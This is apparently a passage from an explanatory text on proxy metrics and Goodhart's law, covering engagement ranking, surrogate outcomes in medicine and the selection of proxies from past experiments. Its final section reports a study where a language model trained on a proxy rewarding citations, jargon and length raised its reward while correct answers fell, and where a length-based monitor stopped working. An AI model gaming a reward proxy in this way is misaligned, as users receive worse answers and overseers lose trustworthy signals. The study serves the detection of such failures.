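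The summary task also shows that a rising rating can be hard to interpret. As the search went on, people rated the summaries more highly, but the summaries' overlap with one written by a person didn't change significantly. The ratings could have drifted away from quality. But the summaries also got shorter, and participants were asked to shorten the articles while keeping their meaning, so a shorter summary with the same overlap may have been better. Overlap with a single reference is also only a rough proxy for quality.

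Changing the rating scale cannot give raters knowledge they lack. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale that included "unsure", yet after the model was tuned they more often accepted wrong answers about a story with complete confidence. Changing what people do before they rate may help more. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

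### When the rating is the target

For some goals, a person's impression is the right measure. If someone adjusts a holiday photograph to suit their own taste, no expert can show that they chose the wrong colours. Likewise, if the makers of the reading app want reading to feel comfortable, the preference for 55-character lines in Dyson and Kipping's experiment matters more than reading speed.

Comfort can also matter when the goal is learning, because people tend to abandon things they dislike. Deslauriers and colleagues worry that students who feel they aren't learning will lose motivation, but they didn't recommend going back to lectures. In another course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of term about why a fluent lesson can feel more effective than it is. By the end of term, over 65% of students reported feeling more positive about the effectiveness of active learning.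 The course had no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the talk.

Even matters of pure taste need more than one rating, because the winner's curse still applies and people can tire of something they liked at first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) blames the failed update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's praise on the first day and find it irritating a month later, so a company that wants lasting satisfaction has to ask again then.

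## Clicks and time spent as measures of value

People seldom rate what they read or watch, so search engines, video sites and social networks rank much of their content by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. Engagement stands in for the content's value to the person, who may not know that value until later.

### What a click records

Whether people click on an item depends partly on where it appears. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first result and 30% of those click on it, while only 20% look at the tenth result and half of those click on it. Out of a hundred searches, the first result gets 27 clicks and the tenth gets 10, even though people who look at the tenth are more likely to click on it. Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of the item's appeal by rotating the same items through different positions, as *The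 Ranking Effect* (2025) did with screenshots of a Reddit feed and 585 participants.

Other clicks come from curiosity about a headline or thumbnail, and some follow a failed one. A searcher whose first result was useless goes back and clicks on another, so two clicks can mean less success than one. Someone who finds the answer in the list of results may not click at all. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has tried to allow for failed clicks by counting a click as successful if the user doesn't come back within 20 seconds, according to a talk published by the website-testing company VWO. That rule removes the most obvious failures, but someone can also spend 20 seconds on a confusing page.

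### Worse search results, more revenue

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives used query share and revenue to judge the company's progress, so by those measures the bug was a large improvement. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant compared with the results.

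Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users see each version, so the number of users can't be used to judge the versions. Sessions per user should rise when people are satisfied, because they come back more often. Queries per session should fall when people find their answers sooner, but they also fall when people give up.

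In an invented example, a search engine user has 20 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 40 queries. Worse results cut the number of sessions to 19 but raise the queries per session to 2.4. Total queries rise 14% to 45.6, even though the user comes back less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user, and reducing queries per session only if people still complete their tasks.

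Time spent is ambiguous in the same way, so a company that uses it to measure value can record an improvement when its users are worse off. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events to attend. Those who could search only by chatting with a language model took longer, put a lower price on the event they chose and were less satisfied with both the event and the search.

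The choice of measure matters more as machine-learning systems improve. Harry Shum, Microsoft's research head, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no measure of user satisfaction is perfect, and that the stand-in strongly influences the results once the systems are powerful enough.

### YouTube's change from clicks to minutes

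In 2011, YouTube's engineers trained its recommendation system to maximise clicks. Business Insider reports that viewing numbers surged, but the team noticed that people were switching from video to video instead of watching them through. In 2012, the company began to favour videos that kept people watching. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that the change started with suggested videos and then reached search.

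YouTube told its creators that the old system had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. It said total viewing time rose immediately after the change. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* instead reports that the average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes during 2012, but that views and total time both fell. Total time could have fallen only if views dropped by more than 14%. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, so YouTube's statement is probably more reliable.

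After the change, YouTube lost clicks at first but later gained in *retention*, meaning that more people kept coming back. The source for this is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms.

Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, but it was also flawed. YouTube justified switching to it by saying that people who watch more must be happier with what they find. Fortune (2019) later reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time".

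### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how that inference can fail even if a company cares only about its users' welfare. They compare a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have wanted more crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

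In their model, a user with an impulsive side and a considered side sees a stream of similar items. The impulsive side reacts first to each item. With probability *p*, the item makes the user continue automatically. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay.

The considered side gets an average value of *v* from each item until it loses interest, and it stays interested after each item with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The considered side can't interrupt an impulse, but it decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts what a typical visit will be worth. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its judgement as the user's true welfare.

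A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the considered side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each worth *v* − *W*. In the second phase, only impulse keeps the user there. The chance of seeing at least one more item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each costs *W* and brings no benefit. Adding the phases gives

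welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A higher *p* lengthens the session and reduces welfare, because the impulsive phase has both effects. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so the considered side wants ten items on average. The fourth column of the table shows a second case, in which items that are harder to resist are also more enjoyable, with *v* equal to 1.5 + 0.4*p*.

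| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items per session | Welfare if value is fixed | Welfare if value rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 (user stays away) |

With a fixed value, the company sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 while the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when *p* is about 0.83 and welfare has reached zero. Beyond that point a visit would leave the user worse off, so they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

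Longer sessions can also accompany higher welfare. If the company had left *p* at zero and made its content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 13/14, sessions would also have grown to 14 items, but welfare would have risen to 7. The company can't tell the two cases apart by session length, which is the same in both. In the fourth column, more impulsive content helps at first and then does harm, which is overoptimisation.

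The model assumes that users know how much they will regret a visit. Someone who underestimates the impulsive phase might keep visiting even when each visit makes them worse off. Even if users predict correctly, their return shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. In the table, the user comes back whether welfare is 6 or 1.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with considered preferences on a real service in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether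 they wanted to see more like them.

Readers rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than political tweets in the chronological feed. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, but also a little happier.

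Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The extra time therefore came with a very small increase in users' stated preference for tweets in general and a decrease for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

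A 2026 study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests why the political tweets did badly. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says they compared the stated values of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*, users' likes and reposts generally fitted their values, but they often replied to posts to argue.

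Bonk (2026) reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that replies made up less than 7% of interactions. A rare signal can still dominate a ranking if it has enough weight. If a reply counted 15 times as much as a like, 7 replies would outweigh 93 likes. X's former head of product blamed the platform's prediction of replies for promoting content that makes people angry, and said that X changed the weight of that prediction in 2026. People may still want to see posts that conflict with their values, since some want to know what their opponents think.

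### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The Twitter audit measured reactions to single tweets, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested effects over about seven weeks. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing.

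That comparison included only about 1,200 people, and its margin of error for engagement was about ±0.11 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The comparison could easily have missed a typical effect, good or bad.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as credible news or posts likely to appeal to both political sides. On average, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between political groups decreased slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. However, participants reported slightly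 worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change.

The increase on X suggests that its normal ranking wasn't even maximising the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. The experiment shows that "value" can mean several things. Of the two rankings that worsened people's experience most, one added news from credible outlets and the other added posts that challenged political stereotypes. Yet the news ranking was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility. A platform would have to choose which of these outcomes to target before it could say whether time spent was a good proxy.

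Smaller studies let people describe the feed they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they put together differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews with users, who preferred them to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Users who instead entered their preferences manually preferred the resulting feed about as often as the baseline, so the benefit depended on how users were asked.

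### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

Clicks can predict value well until a site starts ranking by them. Suppose all creators spend four fifths of their working time on content and the rest on titles and thumbnails. An hour on content adds one unit of value and one click, while an hour on titles and thumbnails adds three clicks and no value. Someone who works 10 hours produces 8 units of value and gets 14 clicks, and someone who works 20 hours produces 16 units and gets 28, so clicks predict value perfectly.

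The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law appears once the site ranks by clicks, because the first creator can then spend one hour on content and nine on titles. This also earns 28 clicks but produces a sixteenth of the value. The site's old data contained no such videos, so a model trained on it would rate the two creators equally.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses a more general version, in which creators can work on quality or use easier tricks that also raise engagement. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement if the content stays fixed, but once creators adapt, it can produce less than ranking directly by quality.

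YouTube's creators adapted within months of the change to watch time. YouTube wrote that some had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. The company told both groups that this wouldn't help, because it was rewarding the length of the whole viewing session. Cunningham and colleagues recount a more serious case at Facebook, which found in 2019 that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. The administrators mainly reposted content that had already attracted high engagement elsewhere.

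Ordinary experiments miss most of this effect. When a platform changes the ranking for a small group of users, creators have little reason to change what they make, and users inside and outside the group still see posts from the same supply. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that a ranking can therefore seriously damage what is available even when experiments find little effect on individual users. The cases from YouTube and Facebook show that creators respond, but not how much value is lost. Adaptation could also help, and Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce hostility more if a whole platform adopted them.

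### What engagement gets right

Despite these problems, engagement contains information about what people want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have run such comparisons for months or years, and that users without engagement ranking also come back less. Impulse alone can't easily explain this, because opening an app the next day is a more deliberate choice than watching one more video.

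In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, so it isn't a neutral standard of quality either. Engagement ranking may not fully explain the difference, because the normal rankings also included quality filters.

Workshop participants found that actions requiring time or effort, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tended to predict retention better than quick ones. Engagement is also more informative when measured over a longer period. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users by removing some of its quality measures. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. In both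 cases the early figures were misleading, so companies that want to make decisions quickly need a way to predict long-term effects.

People's feed preferences also vary partly with how much they use social media. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. These users may spend more time on social media because the algorithm suits them, or they may have grown used to it.

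Surveys can't simply replace clicks, because few people answer them. Platforms have to train models to predict everyone else's answers, and one platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The answers themselves are also a biased proxy, like thumbs-up ratings of chatbots. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world", and on five-point scales they mostly choose 4 or 5.

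Settings that let users control their feeds are also an unreliable measure of what people want. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use them, and the default strongly affects what people appear to want. According to a 2021 document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

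Even rare feedback can improve a ranking when a platform combines it with engagement. Facebook's users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In a 2022 analysis, the company added signals such as clicks on the cross that dismisses a post. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

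## How to test whether a proxy is valid

Readability formulas predicted how well people would understand existing texts, and clicks can predict value until creators start working for clicks. Both signals looked good in the records and misled people who optimised them. A test of proxy validity has to keep three questions apart:

1. Among existing items or people, do higher proxy scores go with higher target scores?
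2. When a change raises the proxy, does the target rise too?
3. Does this still hold for options as extreme as those the search will reach?

Suppose the makers of the reading app collect these invented averages:

| Comparison | Speed (words per minute) | Comprehension (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy articles instead of hard ones, same layout | +60 | +15 |
| Columns widened from 50 to 70 characters | +10 | +1 |
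| Columns widened from 50 to 120 characters | +40 | −6 |
| Automatic scrolling | +10 | −2 |

Reading speed and comprehension rise together across articles. Slightly wider columns also raise both, but much wider columns raise speed and lower comprehension. Automatic scrolling raises speed as much as slightly wider columns do but lowers comprehension, so whether speed is a valid proxy for comprehension depends on how a change raises speed, as well as by how much.

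The makers can use old records only to check whether speed and comprehension are correlated. To find out how a layout change affects them, they need to assign readers to layouts at random and measure both. They also need to test layouts that the search has produced in this way to find out what happens at the extremes, so they can't finish testing before the search begins.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

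Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Trials that measure survival can take years, so they often use a *surrogate outcome*, an earlier measurement such as tumour size, instead. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a surrogate can predict which patients will live longer even though a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on survival. One reason is that a treatment can also affect survival directly, for example through fatal side effects. Larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if the side effects are unrelated to the size of those improvements, but if the side effects grow in proportion to them, improving the surrogate may not help patients at all.

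In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. As *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) puts it, a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. His central condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the real outcome:

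P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In practice, researchers also check that the treatment affects both the surrogate and the real outcome, and that the two are associated.

An invented trial shows what can happen when the central condition fails. It gives 1,000 heart patients a drug against irregular heartbeats and another 1,000 a placebo:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
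| Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats | 500 | 200 |
| Deaths among these patients | 50 (10%) | 28 (14%) |
| Deaths among the other patients | 20 (4%) | 64 (8%) |
| All deaths | 70 | 92 |

The drug greatly reduces irregular heartbeats, and in both groups patients with irregular heartbeats die more often. If we applied the placebo group's death rates to the drug group, we would expect 52 deaths. But the drug also adds 4 percentage points to each patient's risk of death, so 92 die. This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the real outcome, yet makes that outcome worse. Prentice's condition fails because patients with the same heartbeat result die at different rates in the two groups, which researchers could discover only by counting deaths.

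*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug raised the risk of cardiac death. The best-known of these trials is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which studied people who had survived a heart attack. The researchers first checked that the drugs suppressed the patients' irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

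A surrogate can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through it. Suppose a reading app starts to open the next article automatically, which makes everyone read for ten minutes longer, and the extra reading makes people slightly less likely to return. People with more free time both read longer and return more often, so longer reading times still predict return in the records. Someone who reads for 30 minutes with the new feature would have read for only 20 without it. That person has less free time than someone who reads for 30 minutes in the old version, and is less likely to return. Since people with the same reading time return at different rates in the two versions, Prentice's condition fails. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of hidden common cause can make short-term engagement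 rise while long-term retention falls.

### The surrogate index

A single early outcome seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who got the treatment and their early outcomes, while older records contain the early outcomes and the final outcome. The method has two steps:

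index(s, x) = average final outcome in the records for people with early outcomes *s* and background *x*

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without it

Suppose the app's makers want people to remember what they read a month later. In their records, each extra point on a same-day quiz is associated with 0.5 more points on a quiz a month later, and each extra 10 words per minute of reading speed with 0.2 more points. A new layout lowers the same-day score by 2 points and raises speed by 20 words per minute. The index predicts a change of −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 points on the later quiz.

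The estimate is right under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, treatment is as good as random once the analysis allows for people's backgrounds.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds for the early outcomes taken together.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early outcomes and background have the same distribution of final outcomes in the experiment as in the records.

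Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions can't be tested with these two sets of data. The experiment doesn't include the final outcome and the records don't include the treatment, so any pattern in the data is compatible with all three assumptions.

A proxy that works for one kind of ad can fail for another. Suppose an index predicts sales from clicks, based on records of informative ads. People who click on those ads are often interested in the product and go on to buy it. A clickbait ad attracts clicks from people with no interest, so the index would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, because people misled by the ad have little reason to stay.

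Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and the treatment assignments for the other three, then tried to predict the programme's long-term effect in Riverside. Their estimate from the first six quarters of outcomes was close to the measured effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller. They recommend repeating such tests across many programmes to build a library of early outcomes that have predicted long-term effects well.

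The smaller standard error from an index is valid only if the index's assumptions hold. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) warns that the confidence intervals leave out the error that arises when those assumptions fail. The review draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

Optimising a surrogate index can still work better than maximising an early result. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy on 18-month revenue. After the first month, the effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those measured on 18-month revenue. The policy learned from the index also gave similar results to one learned from actual 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that this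 comparison had little statistical power.

### What past experiments can teach

A company that has measured both proxy and target in hundreds of experiments can plot each experiment as a point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the target on the other. Medical researchers do the same with collections of trials, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends the method to test a surrogate index.

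The plot can mislead because both effects come from the same people. Suppose the group with a new layout happens to include more skilled readers. They will read faster and score higher on the quiz, so the point moves up on both axes even if the layout does nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the error. If each experiment has *n* people, half of them in each group, then on average

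measured covariance = true covariance + (4/n) × covariance between people

The last term shrinks only when the experiments get larger. Running more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. To demonstrate this bias, Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling who counts as treated. The shuffled experiments have no true effects, yet their measured effects on the proxy and the target will still be related.

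Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 experiments to show how strong this can be. The true effects on proxy and target had a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The measured correlation should then be

(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.53

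so a weak proxy looks fairly good. The researchers chose exaggerated values, but in their real experiments many proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the target.

To correct for this, they estimate the noise from differences between people within each experiment. They then fit a model in which each measured effect is a true effect plus noise of that size. In the simulated example, this amounts to subtracting 0.014 from the measured covariance of 0.016, which leaves 0.002, and subtracting 0.02 from the measured variance of 0.03, which leaves 0.01. Dividing 0.002 by 0.01 gives the true correlation of 0.2. Bibaut and colleagues instead multiply each person's result by the average result of everyone else in the experiment, so that no one's noise is multiplied by itself.

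These corrections remove noise, but the relation they recover still needs interpreting. If a change can also affect the target directly, without going through the proxy, Bibaut and colleagues must assume that these direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy. Even then, the proxy predicts only the part of the effect that passes through it. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the next experiment resembles past ones.

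*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tests the decisions that a proxy leads to. Suppose the rule is to launch every change that raises the proxy. Adding up the measured effects on the target in all the past experiments where the rule would have launched the change overstates the gain, because the proxy and the target share noise. With the simulated values above, the apparent gain would be eight times the real one (0.016 / 0.002). A proxy that shares a lot of noise with the target can therefore score higher than a better proxy that shares less.

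Their remedy is to split the people in each experiment into groups, for example ten. They apply the rule to nine groups and measure the target in the tenth, then repeat this until each group has been the one measured. Chance variation in the measured group therefore can't affect the decision. The result slightly underestimates how well the rule performs, because the rule uses only nine tenths of the data.

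Chou and colleagues applied this to 123 Netflix experiments. They estimated that a rule using both the company's old proxy and a new one would have increased the total gain in the target by 33%. The p-values, between 0.07 and 0.09, are moderate evidence of an improvement but leave its size uncertain. Without splitting, this rule looked far better than a simpler one based only on the new proxy, but with splitting the two were comparable. Netflix adopted the combined rule.

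### Sensitive proxies and accurate ones

A proxy that tracks the target perfectly is useless if an experiment is too small to detect any change in it. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine both requirements in one measure, the correlation between the proxy's measured effect and the target's true effect:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the target, but its noise variance in a small experiment is ten times the variance of its true effects. Proxy B has a correlation of only 0.4, but its noise variance equals the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.24 and B's is 0.28, so B is the better choice. With ten times as many people, A's quality rises to 0.57 and B's to 0.38, so A is better.

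In a test on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, a proxy combining several measures reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and at most 0.26 for any single measure. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the chance that proxy and target move in the same direction is ½ + arcsin(quality)/π, or about 60% for the combined proxy. That figure includes many experiments with effects too small to matter, but it is still a reason not to act on every small rise in a proxy.

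*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 measures in over 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, where the target was the number of daily users at the end of a month. The more sensitive measures, which detected effects more often, were generally less accurate, meaning that they had a lower correlation with the target. The short-term number of daily users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. The researchers searched for weighted averages of several measures that were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other weighting could improve sensitivity or correlation without reducing the other.

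They then tested one of these proxies on over 500 later experiments. It produced statistically significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term number of daily users. When the long-term target changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term number. It never moved significantly in the wrong direction, though this had happened in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. One weakness is that the researchers chose the proxy by its measured correlation with the target, which shared noise can inflate. They acknowledge that noise makes this relation hard to judge, and refit their proxies every five or six months. They also compare users with a *holdback*, a group that gets none of the changes launched on the proxy's evidence.

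Maximising sensitivity alone can produce a proxy that gives statistically significant results in the wrong direction. Suppose one measure gives test statistics of 8 and −3 in two experiments where the new version is known to be better, and another gives 2.2 in both. The first has the higher average, but in the second experiment it would lead the company to reject an improvement. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) therefore minimises the average one-sided p-value, which barely falls when an already clear result gets stronger but approaches 1 when a result is strongly in the wrong direction. The first measure's average p-value is 0.50 and the second's is 0.014, so this method prefers the second.

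### Netflix's 200 experiments and the industry review

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested an index that uses a measure's values from the first 14 days of an experiment to predict its average over 63 days. They compared its predictions with the actual results of 200 Netflix experiments, which had 1,098 test groups in total, and report that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days and none was significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit at 63 days.

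The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. It also conflicts with the paper's other numbers. About 86.5% of the index results were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results, so at least 7.5% of the conclusions must have differed. Precision and recall are more informative. Missing 35% of good changes is a real drawback, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more experiments would make up for it, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many experiments.

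Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants thought short-term effects rarely reverse in the long term. Reversals were more common with changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. For example, when Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. Effects also often change in size. A Pinterest feature that marked its app icon with a badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

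Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the target itself measured early. They preferred proxies learned from experiments to those learned from records of ordinary use. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, some with the wrong sign. But companies often have too few long experiments to learn proxies this way, and they tend to stop bad changes early, which leaves little evidence about how well a proxy predicts harm.

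One participant described how a good proxy can stop working once a team optimises for it. Suppose activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without giving people more reason to stay. The review concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

This record is encouraging for proxies that are early versions of the target. At Netflix, the 63-day average included the first 14 days. Reading speed and comprehension are different quantities, so the makers of the reading app shouldn't expect them to agree as often.

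### Checks while the search is running

Every few rounds of the search, the makers can measure comprehension, the target, by randomly assigning new readers to the current best layout or the original one and giving both groups the same quiz. Testing both layouts at the same time prevents a change in the readers or texts from being mistaken for an effect of the layout. If the best layout's lead over the original keeps growing in speed but shrinks in comprehension, the search is overoptimising for speed.

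Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of signalling a difference when none exists, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% per check keeps that chance below 5%, but makes real falls harder to detect. Jeunen and Ustimenko describe a correction that lets experimenters look at the results as often as they like.

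Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, propose monitoring the correlation between proxy and target over recent outputs:

rolling correlation at step *t* = corr(M, G) over the last *W* outputs

Researchers tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. The proxy score rose steadily, while the rolling correlation, calculated over 128 outputs, stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. On 320 test questions, correct answers fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model mostly stopped giving an answer in the required form, possibly because its outputs had grown so long that they hit the length limit before the final line.

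The rolling correlation correctly showed that the proxy was unrelated to the target. But it describes differences among recent outputs, so it can stay high while all of them get worse, or fall to zero when they are uniformly good. Calculating the correlation requires the target score of every output in the window, so developers can also plot the average target score without collecting more data.

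The result of a test also depends on how the target is scored. Sahoo and Shenk gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the test questions, the average score would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. The share of correct answers, however, made the collapse obvious.

Another monitor, meant to detect answers that only looked expert, failed completely because it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. Its score soon reached the maximum and could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A monitor should therefore use information that the proxy doesn't reward. The experiment covered one model and one training run, so the size of these effects could differ elsewhere.

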